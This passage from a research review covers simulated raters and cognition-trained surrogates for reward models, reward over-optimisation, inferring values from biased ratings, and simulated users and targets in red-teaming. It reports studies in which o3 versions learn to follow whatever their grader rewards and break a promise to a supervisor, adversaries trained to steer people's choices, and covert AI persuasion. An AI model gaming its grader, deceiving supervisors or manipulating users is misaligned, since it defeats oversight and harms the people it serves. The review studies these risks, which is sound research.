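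Theory-based methods lost their advantage on the verbal problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o, fine-tuned on these problems, had an error of 11.0 points on 100 test problems. Extra training on BEAST's predictions didn't help (11.1 points), but extra training on real people's choices between numerical gambles helped slightly (10.5). Another method used a language model to extract BEAST-style features from the descriptions, such as which option has the better worst case, and had an error of 19.9 points. On numerical gambles from choices13k, BEAST-GB had a lower error than a fine-tuned GPT-4o (9.7 points versus 10.2), a small difference on a test of 104 problems.

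Rating chatbot answers is more like choosing between the verbal gambles, because the rater has to interpret what the text offers and decide how much it is worth. A modest number of real ratings might therefore be more useful for building a surrogate rater than findings about how people weigh stated probabilities.

### General models on unfamiliar experiments

Models like Centaur train on many kinds of task at once, which might be expected to make them more robust. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* gives the most detailed evidence on this. Oh and Gobet fine-tuned fourteen base models on Psych-101, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. They then tested them on new participants in the same experiments and on 18 experiments from Psych-201 that the models had not seen. Their main comparison uses eight Qwen and Llama models that can all read equally long transcripts.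 The table gives NLLs, with the typical probability per choice in brackets:

| Model | Familiar experiments | Unseen experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight | 0.509 (0.60) | 0.788 (0.45) |
| Worst of the eight | 0.537 (0.58) | 1.033 (0.36) |
| Best model without fine-tuning (Qwen3-14B) | 0.647 (0.52) | 0.869 (0.42) |

The eight models were within 0.028 nats of one another on familiar experiments but spread over 0.244 nats on unseen ones. All fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best untuned model on familiar experiments, but only three did on unseen ones.

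Model size matters more on unseen experiments than on familiar ones. After fine-tuning, making a Qwen model ten times larger improved its predictions by only 0.014 nats on familiar experiments but by 0.104 on unseen ones. For Llama models the figures were 0.026 and 0.172. With a big enough adapter, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched Oh and Gobet's own reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur on familiar tasks. A developer who tested only on such tasks would see little reason to pay for a large model, but could then get much worse predictions when the task changed.

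Adding more participants would probably not solve this. Each doubling of the training data helped less than the one before, and for the largest Qwen model the gains on familiar experiments fell from 0.016 to 0.008 nats. But Oh and Gobet kept all 160 experiments in every subset and varied only the number of participants in each. They didn't measure what a wider range of experiments would add, though they suspect it would help more. Someone collecting ratings faces a similar choice between buying more ratings of the same kind of answer and covering more kinds.

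#### Reconciling this with Centaur's gain

These results seem to conflict with the average gain of 0.28 that Binz and colleagues found for Centaur on unfamiliar Psych-201 tasks. That gain is a Cohen's d, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.244, which is in nats. If the scores are normally distributed, a d of 0.28 means that a random score from Centaur would beat a random score from its base model about 58% of the time.

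The comparisons also differ. Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with the Llama model they built it from, which shows what fine-tuning added. For their count of three out of fourteen, Oh and Gobet compared every fine-tuned model, however small, with the best untuned model in their study. Suppose fine-tuning lowers a small model's NLL on unseen experiments from 1.10 to 0.95. The model has improved by 0.15 nats, but it is still 0.081 nats worse than the untuned Qwen3-14B. Both findings would be correct, because fine-tuning can improve a model without making it the best predictor available.

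Model size matters here too, because transfer improved with size and Centaur is five times larger than Oh and Gobet's largest model. The test sets also differed. Oh and Gobet used 18 experiments chosen from Psych-201, while Binz and colleagues averaged over tasks they describe only as new to Centaur. The two averages weight experiments differently as well. An experiment in which scores vary widely can have a large effect on the average NLL but a small one on the average d, because d is measured relative to that variation.

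The small Centaur that Asano and colleagues built did worse than its base model in most of their cross-task comparisons, so differences in method don't explain everything. Together, the studies suggest that fine-tuning on psychology experiments probably helps a large model on unfamiliar experiments, on average, but can make a small model's predictions worse. The standard error of Centaur's average gain is 0.10, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. A developer who can't test a fine-tuned model on the new task should at least compare it with a larger untuned model on several tasks that neither has seen.

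### What would change for a surrogate rater

The material being judged would change first. A surrogate trained on ratings of travel advice might have to judge medical advice or computer code. Researchers have measured this kind of shift for gambles and for psychology experiments, and the loss in performance ranged from slight, when the new problems came from the same family, to severe. None of those tests involved ratings of AI outputs, so a developer can't use them to determine how large the shift from travel advice to computer code is.

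Incentives and populations also changed in these studies, but both changed at once, as they did between the laboratory and choices13k. They could easily change in AI development too. A company might replace part-time online workers with salaried specialists, or start paying bonuses to raters who agree with their colleagues. Such a bonus would reward raters for guessing the majority view, and a surrogate trained on earlier ratings would have no examples of that. To separate the effects of incentives and population, a developer could randomly assign raters from one population to different pay schemes for judging the same answers, then have raters from another population judge those answers under the same schemes.

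More capable AI outputs are a harder problem, because nobody can collect human ratings of outputs that don't exist yet. Suppose that raters notice 80% of the serious mistakes in today's answers, but only 40% of the subtler mistakes that a better model makes. A surrogate that had learned how often people catch the old mistakes might still predict 80%. For every 100 flawed answers from the better model, it would then predict that raters approve 20, when they would actually approve 60.

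In the studies of gambles and psychology experiments, the material doesn't get steadily harder for people to judge, as it does here. Oh and Gobet note that nobody has tested whether such models extrapolate reliably to outcomes more extreme than any in Psych-101. The surrogate's abilities could make the error worse. Chat models already predict that people will choose more rationally than they do, and a model that can detect a subtle mistake may also predict that human raters will notice it.

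In all of these cases, nobody chooses the new material based on how the surrogate will score it. Training an assistant against the surrogate's ratings is riskier, because training favours outputs the surrogate scores highly, including those it overrates. None of the transfer tests on gambles or psychology experiments measured this risk, because their designers chose the test problems without regard to the models' mistakes.

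## Can simulated raters supply the training signal for a reward model?

No published study appears to have trained a reward model on the judgements of Centaur or any similar model. The closest evidence comes from chat models prompted to rate answers in place of people. Their ratings can improve an assistant cheaply, but they also reflect preferences that people don't share, and training can exaggerate these. A cognition-trained model might have the advantage of helping to separate what raters value from the mistakes they make.

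### A simulated crowd

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulated crowd of raters so that researchers could try out training methods without paying people. They created 13 raters by prompting several of OpenAI's models with different instructions and examples. When they used the crowd for training, they reversed 25% of its choices at random. A thousand simulated ratings cost $6, compared with $300 for human ones.

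Before the random reversals, the crowd agreed with the majority of three human raters 65% of the time, about as often as another human did (66%). A single GPT-4 prompt did about as well, so agreement alone didn't justify building a crowd. But the single prompt was too consistent. Dubois and colleagues measured how often one rating differed from the majority of three others from the same source, and found rates of 35% for people, 43% for the crowd with reversals and only 10% for the single prompt.

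This affected what researchers would learn from the simulation. With human ratings, training hard against the reward model eventually made the assistant worse, and the crowd reproduced this over-optimisation. GPT-4's ratings did not, so a researcher relying on them would have concluded that training could safely continue much longer than it can with human ratings.

Dubois and colleagues trained and tested methods in the simulation, then did the same with people. The two rankings of the methods closely matched, with a correlation of 0.98 (0.94 counting only the models they trained themselves). The scores differed more. In the simulation, ChatGPT won 61% of comparisons with a reference model and their best trained model won 47%. With human raters, the trained model won 55% and ChatGPT won 53%.

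The best training settings also differed between simulated and human feedback, partly because the reward models' scores were on different scales. If people choose answer A over B 70% of the time and a more consistent simulator does so 90% of the time, A's lead in reward score is 0.85 points with the human ratings and 2.20 with the simulated ones. The penalty for drifting from the starting model should scale with this lead, so a penalty tuned on the simulator would be about 2.6 times too strong for the human ratings.

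Dubois and colleagues also asked people to judge assistants trained on each kind of rating:

| Source of the ratings used in training | Wins against the reference model, judged by people |
|---|---|
| People | 55% |
| A single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| None (before training on ratings) | 44% |
| The simulated crowd | 43% |

They describe this as a trade-off in which a more faithful simulator trains a worse model. But real people are as faithful as a rater can be, and their ratings trained the best model. More likely, the simulated crowd matched how inconsistent human raters are but missed some of what they notice. A surrogate that matches people's error rate may therefore still be a poor source of training data.

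The study is now mostly of historical interest. It used a 7-billion-parameter model and simple one-message requests. Its 16 human raters qualified by agreeing with the researchers on more than 70% of test questions.

### What cheap ratings buy

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and AI preference data at equal cost. They estimated that a human comparison costs $1.30, while generating and labelling a pair of answers with AI costs about one cent for general helpfulness and two cents for summaries. For $1,000, a developer could buy 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 AI comparisons on helpfulness. The researchers trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a model directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

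With AI data, performance improved mostly within the first few hundred dollars of spending, then levelled off. Human data helped little at those budgets. On helpfulness, two of the three models did better with $13,000 of the best human data than they ever did with AI data. On summaries, human data never matched AI data. Splitting the money between the two sources didn't help, though *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a more deliberate combination, in which labels checked by people guide the AI raters.

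This is good evidence that AI ratings are useful, but weaker evidence that they can replace human ones. The answers in the two datasets came from different sources, so the labels were not the only difference between them. A language model also judged the results. It agreed with two of the researchers on 66% to 78% of a small sample, which is similar to how often the researchers agreed with each other (60% and 80% on the two tasks). But if language models share preferences that people lack, a model used as a judge will give higher scores to assistants that have learned those preferences.

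Models can favor features of an answer that people don't. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or flattery, and compared which version models and people chose. The models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. Chat models used as judges picked the more flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time.

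Reward models can also develop strong biases from weak patterns in their training data. In a sample of the training data for four of the reward models, raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer in a pair used it. Yet the reward models' choices differed from people's on more than half of the jargon pairs. A surrogate with only a slight bias could therefore produce a reward model with a large one.

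Simulated raters are also too similar to one another. In *TaP* (2025), language models agreed with each other on more than 90% of comparisons, while people agreed on close to 80%. Giving the raters personas may not solve this. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) tested methods for predicting individual raters' labels. For human raters, the best methods used information about who was rating. When Llama 2 simulated the raters, methods without that information did better on some of the data, perhaps because the personas didn't give each rater consistent habits.

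### When the score rises and quality falls

Measuring over-optimisation with real people is expensive, because small changes in quality take many ratings to detect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, and treated its score as the true quality of an answer (the "gold" score). They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on most of those labels. Then they optimised a language model against the proxies and measured how the gold score changed.

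They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For both, they measured how far the answers had drifted from the original model's using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Writing d for its square root, they found that these curves fitted the results:

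- Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's faults then lower it. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so it is easy to work through an example. Suppose that α is 0.8 and β is 0.2, and that the proxy's score simply equals d. These numbers are invented, but the gold scores follow from the curve:

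| Answers written (n) | Proxy score of the chosen answer | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.65 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

Quality peaks at around 100 answers, and by 60,000 it has fallen almost to its level at four, but a developer who saw only the proxy's score would see steady progress. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted their later results up to 60,000.

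Random errors in the proxy can't fully explain the decline. If its score were the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable, each extra proxy point would bring an average of half a point of real quality. Progress would slow but never reverse. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better in all the training pairs, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Larger proxies and more data reduced the problem. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

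A reward model trained on a surrogate's ratings can diverge from the surrogate, and the surrogate can also diverge from people. Gao and colleagues' method measures only the first gap when the surrogate takes the human's role. They acknowledge that their own study similarly doesn't capture differences between the labels and what people really want. They also calculate that, under some simplifying assumptions, retraining the proxy on fresh labels k times during reinforcement learning would raise the final gold score by βd ln k. A surrogate makes fresh labels easy to get, but they would only bring the reward model closer to the surrogate.

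Later work has clarified how much extra data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They proved, for a simplified version of the problem, that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Their experiments fitted the predicted dependence on M closely. Once K exceeds about ln M, further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

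If this formula is right, the low price of AI ratings helps less than it seems to. The 98,000 AI comparisons that $1,000 buys would support only about 1.3 times as much improvement as 769 human comparisons, even if both kinds were equally good. The improvement is also by the rater's own standards, so more ratings from a surrogate can't make up for its differences from people.

### Models that follow their grader

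Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might no longer hold once models became capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies a related danger, that a model learns to work out what its grader rewards and do that, regardless of what its developers intended. In ordinary training, this is hard to tell apart from doing what the developers intended, because the grader usually rewards the same behavior.

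To separate them, Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training, and further trained two copies of each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and company leaders preferred honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders preferred finishing the task. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

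| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed wishes changed the early version's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests in which the grader and another party disagreed about harmless style choices. Disagreements between two non-graders had much less effect, so the late version had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

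The result comes from one training run, and products normally get safety training that these versions lacked. The grader was also automatic and had stated preferences, while a model would have to discover a surrogate's weaknesses. But a surrogate built to reproduce human mistakes would reward the same mistakes every time it graded. If raters tend to miss errors near the end of a long answer, for example, training would reward a model that follows its grader for learning this, and the model could then exploit the same weakness in real people.

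### Values or mistakes?

Ideally, developers would train a reward model on what raters value and leave out their mistakes. Testing the model on ratings it hasn't seen doesn't show whether they have succeeded. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out, if the new ratings come from the same pool of raters, they will also contain any bias the pool shares. The model can then pass the test by reproducing that bias.

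A cognitive model looks like a natural solution, since psychologists study how people's choices depart from their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why predicting choices isn't enough. They describe a person as a combination of a reward function R, which represents what the person values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the result, p(R). Suppose that a rater always chooses the longer answer:

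| What the rater values | How the rater chooses | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers | Picks what they value | The longer answer |
| Short answers | Picks the opposite of what they value | The longer answer |

The rater's choices are equally consistent with these two descriptions. The second is absurd, but the same problem arises with a realistic alternative, in which the rater values accuracy and mistakes length for a sign of it. A developer who accepts the first description will train an assistant to ramble.

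Armstrong and Mindermann find that simplicity, which scientists often use to choose between theories that fit equally well, doesn't help here. They measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Reversing both the values and the planner adds only a few characters to the program, so the absurd description is about as simple as the sensible one. One of the simplest descriptions is that people want exactly what they choose and never make mistakes. A realistic description has to be longer because it includes details such as how an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

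Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, as a perfect surrogate would, so making Centaur's predictions more accurate would not solve the problem. The observer also needs what they call normative assumptions, about what people value or what counts as a mistake. People evidently share some of these, because they often agree about when somebody has acted irrationally.

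Psychology experiments do supply one such assumption. In a slot-machine game, researchers tell volunteers to win as many points as possible. If the volunteers want points, then choices that predictably lose points are mistakes, and researchers can learn the pattern of mistakes. A similar method could work for rating. Researchers could have raters judge answers to questions with known solutions, pad some of the answers with useless text, and measure how much the padding sways the ratings. They could then subtract that effect when the same people rate essays or advice.

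This would work only if padding has the same effect on essays as on questions with known solutions. Researchers would have to check, because models trained on one kind of choice often predict another kind badly. Centaur also isn't designed for this, because it gives a single probability for each choice and has no separate settings for values and mistakes. Comparing its predictions for a padded and an unpadded answer would show how much padding changes the predicted choice, but not whether people would endorse that influence.

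### Learning values with the wrong model of a person

Researchers have studied what happens when a machine infers someone's values using a mistaken model of how that person chooses. The usual assumption is noisy rationality, meaning people are more likely to choose better options but sometimes choose worse ones. The Bradley–Terry rule rests on the same assumption about raters.

In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that this assumption did much more damage than irrationality itself. Short-sighted people, for example, may walk to a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a larger one further away. An observer who knows this can allow for it, but one who assumes noisy rationality will conclude that the far reward can't be worth much more to them than the near one. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who can't judge a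 cheaper package on its merits and buys the flashy one. A robot that doesn't realise this will learn that the shopper values flashy packaging. In extreme cases, such errors push the inference towards the opposite of what the person values.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one about how accurate the model of the person has to be. The discouraging result is that, when actions can vary continuously, one can always construct a person who differs only slightly from the model but whose inferred values are badly wrong. The construction is contrived, though, because the person has to deviate from the model at exactly the actions the observer happened to see.

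The encouraging result rules out such cases by requiring choices to respond smoothly to values. Roughly, as something becomes more valuable to a person, an option that has become less attractive can't become more attractive again. Then, on average,

squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence between the person and the model,

where c is larger when choices reveal more about values. If c is 1 and the divergence is 0.05 nats, the squared error is at most 0.10, and halving the divergence halves the limit. Hong and colleagues also tested simulated biases and real human play in a game about landing a spacecraft, and found that small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the inferred values.

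That is a good argument for improving models of people, but it doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Hong and colleagues assume that someone who knew exactly how a person turns values into choices could recover the values, but they don't explain how to get that knowledge. Their result is also about models that describe how choices would change if the person's values were different, which Centaur doesn't do.

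### Telling the training what counts as bias

Some researchers avoid modelling the whole person and correct for particular biases instead. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add one number to the Bradley–Terry rule for each rater:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) + θₖ(δ(A) − δ(B))).

The developer declares an attribute, such as being long. The variable δ is 1 for an answer that has the attribute and 0 for one that doesn't, and θₖ is how strongly rater k favours the attribute regardless of quality. Training estimates each rater's θₖ along with the assistant's parameters, so θₖ accounts for part of a biased choice and the choice counts less as evidence of quality.

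The identification problem reappears here in a form that is easy to calculate. If every rater chooses a long answer over a short one 70% of the time, the long answer's quality and the raters' bias toward length together give it a lead of 0.85 points. The long answer could be better by 0.85 points with no bias, better by 0.35 with a bias of 0.5, or no better at all with a bias of 0.85. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the ratings can be used to estimate how biased raters are relative to one another, provided their work overlaps enough, but not their average bias, which is the part that doesn't cancel out.

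The developer therefore has to choose the average. By default, the method leaves the assistant showing the attribute about as often as it did before training. The developer can instead set a target, such as having the attribute appear in half of all answers. Ferrara and colleagues call this a normative decision that the developer can't derive from the labels.

They tested BA-DPO on answers signed with names that suggested a gender and a race, using simulated raters with known biases. Ordinary DPO raised the probability of the favoured kind of name from an even split to 0.96, and BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of that shift. With 227 real raters, BA-DPO removed about half of the extra length that DPO added, with no loss in quality according to their judge. Nobody knows how much of the real raters' preference for length was a mistake, so the second result can't show whether half was the right amount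 to remove.

The method also corrects only for biases the developer has declared. When Ferrara and colleagues declared just one of the two attributes in the names, the assistant kept the other bias, and the correction for the declared one was incomplete. Bharadwaj and colleagues likewise had to choose five features in advance. They added training pairs in which the exaggerated answer is rejected, which reduced how often their reward models disagreed with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. *PEBS* (2026) needs no such list because it corrects for a simpler problem, differences in how raters use a 0–100 scale.

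A cognition-trained model might help developers decide which attributes to declare by predicting which irrelevant changes to an answer would sway raters. Experiments with known right answers could then help developers estimate the average bias that they can't detect from ordinary ratings. Neither would settle whether developers should correct for raters' liking for a warm tone, for example, or respect it as a preference.

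## Can simulated people take part in red-teaming?

A model that predicts what sways a rater could also help developers test whether an AI system misleads its users. Developers already widely use simulated people to test AI agents. These simulations are useful for finding failures, but much less reliable for estimating how often failures happen or how real people would react. The best evidence that a model of people can expose a human weakness comes from small neural networks fitted to people's behavior in simple games, not from language models.

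### Users and targets

Testers use a simulated user to see what the system under test does. They use a simulated target to predict how a person would react, by checking whether the target changes its mind, hands over money or accepts a false claim.

Simulated users and simulated targets need different kinds of accuracy. If a system gives a simulated user instructions for making a poison, the transcript records the failure. The simulated user only has to be plausible, meaning that a real person might have asked the same thing. When a simulated target accepts a false claim, the transcript shows only that one model misled another. This result is hard to interpret until someone has shown that the target reacts as people do.

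To estimate an AI agent's failure rate, a tester needs simulated users who are representative as well as plausible. Suppose the agent fails in 2% of conversations with people who explain themselves clearly and 30% with people who are vague. If 40% of real users are vague, the agent fails 13.2% of the time. If only 5% of simulated users are vague, the test gives a failure rate of 3.4%, about a quarter of the true figure. But 1,000 simulated conversations would still include about 15 failures with vague users, enough for a developer to notice the problem and start fixing it.

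### Simulated users are too easy to serve

The largest comparison uses τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and shop customers and a program checks whether the final bookings or orders are correct. A language model normally plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 451 people with 31 simulators in the customer's role, using the same 165 tasks and the same agent.

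The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% at best. A developer who relied on the simulator with the highest success rate would expect the agent to fail 22.2% of the time instead of 36.4%.

The simulated customers were easier to deal with than real ones. They tended to give all their details at once, while people often left some out. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Real customers were also more likely to complain.

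Four of the simulators were specially trained to imitate users or humanlike behaviour, which makes them the closest in this study to cognition-trained models. The agent did worse with them than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following the task instructions. One of them sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. The best specialised simulator scored 67.2 on an overall index of similarity to human users, compared with 76.0 for the best general-purpose simulator and 92.7 for people measured against each other. At least three of the four had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger models with similar training might do better. Prompting isn't an easy fix either. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona for GPT-5-mini based on what they had learned about real customers, its score on a subset of the tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

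Even the human success rate depends on whether people or an automatic check judge success. People thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those that passed.

#### Errors that cancel out

An overall success rate can be about right while the results for particular tasks are badly wrong. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shopping tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six levels of difficulty. They defined the levels by how many times out of five the agent had succeeded with a simulated user, so its average success rate with simulated users was 50% by design. Its success rate with people in the United States was fairly close, at 45.2%.

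But the agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five attempts with the simulated user, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five. Chance explains some of the first gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task would still fail all five attempts about a third of the time.

The simulated user also represented some people less accurately than others. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for White speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second, but a developer who tested only with simulated users would have had no sign of this difference. On the full set of shopping tasks, changing only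 the model that played the user moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

Both studies are about customer service, and Zhou and colleagues warn that other settings, including clinical ones, need their own comparisons with people. In a mental-health safety test, the same habits could do more damage. Someone at risk of suicide may only hint at it over many messages. If a simulated user instead describes the problem fully in the first message, a system could pass the test and still miss the hints a real person would give. This is a guess based on how simulators behave as shoppers, and checking it would take real conversations with people in distress, or records of them.

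### An attack trained on a model and tried on people

The most informative experiment on simulated targets predates today's chat models. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, fitted small neural networks to the choices people made in three simple games. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to influence the fitted model's choices, because training it directly on people would have taken far too many rounds of play. Finally, they had new volunteers play against the adversary.

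| Game | What the adversary controlled | People used to fit the model | New people tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares, hoping for a reward | When each square would pay out, with 25 payouts for each | 484 | 157 | People chose the adversary's preferred square 70% of the time |
| Press a key for common shapes but not for rare ones | The order of the shapes | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors per person, against 9.5 with a random order |
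| Invest money with a partner over ten rounds | How much the partner paid back | 232 | 209 | The partner earned more than one that acted at random |

In the first game, both squares offered the same number of payouts, so a player with no reason to prefer either would choose each about half the time. The same method can serve helpful aims. In the third game, Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary to make the two players' earnings more equal, and it did so with another 155 people.

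The results show that a model fitted to ordinary play can reveal how people respond to manipulation, even though nobody in its training data had faced an adversary. The effect was weaker in people than in the model. In the first game, the adversary got the fitted model to choose the preferred square 76.4% of the time, and its advantage over an even split was about three-quarters as large with people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that differences between the two groups of volunteers may explain some of the gap.

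Over-optimisation was a risk here too, since the adversary could have learned to exploit quirks of the fitted model that people don't share. The games probably limited this risk by restricting what the adversary could do. It could only decide, for example, which squares would pay out, within a fixed budget, whereas a chatbot can write anything. Dezfouli and colleagues also kept their networks small to reduce the risk. They warn that an adversary may push the model into situations unlike any in its training data, where its predictions will be poor. They suggest refitting the model to the new volunteers' choices and repeating the process.

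They also tested a surrogate that learns differently from people. They trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard formula for learning from rewards, and it got the formula to choose the preferred square 73.4% of the time. The same adversary succeeded only 58.1% of the time against the network fitted to people, and the adversary that worked on people succeeded only 55.2% of the time against Q-learning. Testing for manipulation on the wrong kind of target would mostly reveal that target's own weaknesses, which is a reason for caution about using chat models as targets. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) puts chat models through versions of two of these games, but it studies the models' own vulnerabilities, which may differ from people's.

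A failed attack on a simulated target is also weaker evidence than a successful attack on people, because people may be vulnerable in ways that the target isn't. The 70% result shows that the weakness exists, but an adversary trained directly on people might have done better.

### Simulated targets in conversation

Manipulating someone through conversation is much more complicated than deciding when a square pays out, and chat models are poor at predicting which arguments work. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. In each pair, the poster had credited one reply with changing their view but not the other. Eight models, playing the poster, judged each reply separately.

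The models were wrong on 41% to 46% of the replies, when guessing would be wrong on 50%. Some of those errors may come from the human data, since people may not have read every reply or given credit for every one that persuaded them. But the models also agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people, so using several models as a panel of targets would not solve the problem.

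Two models with nearly the same error rate would also give very different warnings:

| Target | Errors | Replies judged persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 50% |
| GLM-4.7 | 44.3% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.6% | 79.6% |

The last column follows from the two kinds of error that Chen and colleagues report. GLM-4.7, for example, rejected replies that had worked (30.9% of all judgements) more often than it accepted ones that hadn't (13.4%). A developer using it as a target would overestimate how hard people are to persuade, and one using Gemini would underestimate it. Every model also became harder to persuade when the prompt asked it to judge as an observer instead of playing the person.

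People were also more likely to be persuaded by replies that brought in something new, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. A safety team that used models like these as targets to find out which arguments are dangerous could end up guarding against the wrong ones.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had people converse with GPT-5 and rate their agreement with a claim after each of its messages. Roughly half barely changed their ratings. The others changed theirs a lot early on, then went partway back. A simulated person whose opinion shifts a little with every message could therefore match the average change and still be unlike nearly everyone in the study.

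Moore and colleagues then built a simulated target that keeps an explicit record of several linked beliefs. A language model breaks each message into separate claims, a formula adjusts the probability of each belief based on those claims, and the language model writes a reply that fits the result. The researchers tested this target and an ordinary chat model playing the same role against what they call a naive persuader. The chat model moved 7.6 points towards the persuader's side on a 100-point scale, while the new target moved 6.9 points away.

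Another language model scored how humanlike the conversations were, giving the new target's 81 out of 100, real ones 80, and the ordinary chat model's 65. This is modest support for the new target, because a conversation can look human even if the arguments that work in it would not work on a person. The choice of simulated target also changed which AI models appeared most persuasive. If two targets rank the same persuaders differently, at least one ranking is wrong, and only a comparison with people can show which.

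### Two results that a surrogate should reproduce

A simulated target can match an average by luck or tuning, but matching the differences between conditions in a large human experiment is harder. Two studies from 2026 report differences that would make good tests.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for everyday purposes. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Support for a specific proposal moved by about 1 percentage point in the first group and 21 in the second. The 1-point shift could be due to chance, though a more sensitive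 measure combining three questions detected a small effect.

The covert effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw a mention. Passing mentions were also shorter and evidently much weaker than a conversation devoted to the subject. Being in the covert group raised people's chance of encountering at least one covert argument by 51 percentage points. If those arguments had worked as well as the open conversation, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18, but it was only 0.034.

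To reproduce this, simulated people would have to raise subjects about as often as real users do, and then mostly ignore a passing remark. They should also show some suspicion, since people in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them and less willing to keep using it. A test that begins with the persuasive conversation skips the step in which users raise the subject, and could make a covert campaign look far more dangerous than it is.

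Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in written conversations about British policies. The table shows how many more points the AI moved opinion, on a 100-point scale:

| Human persuaders | AI's lead |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
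| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| The same coached debaters, with the AI limited to human speed and length | 0.0 |

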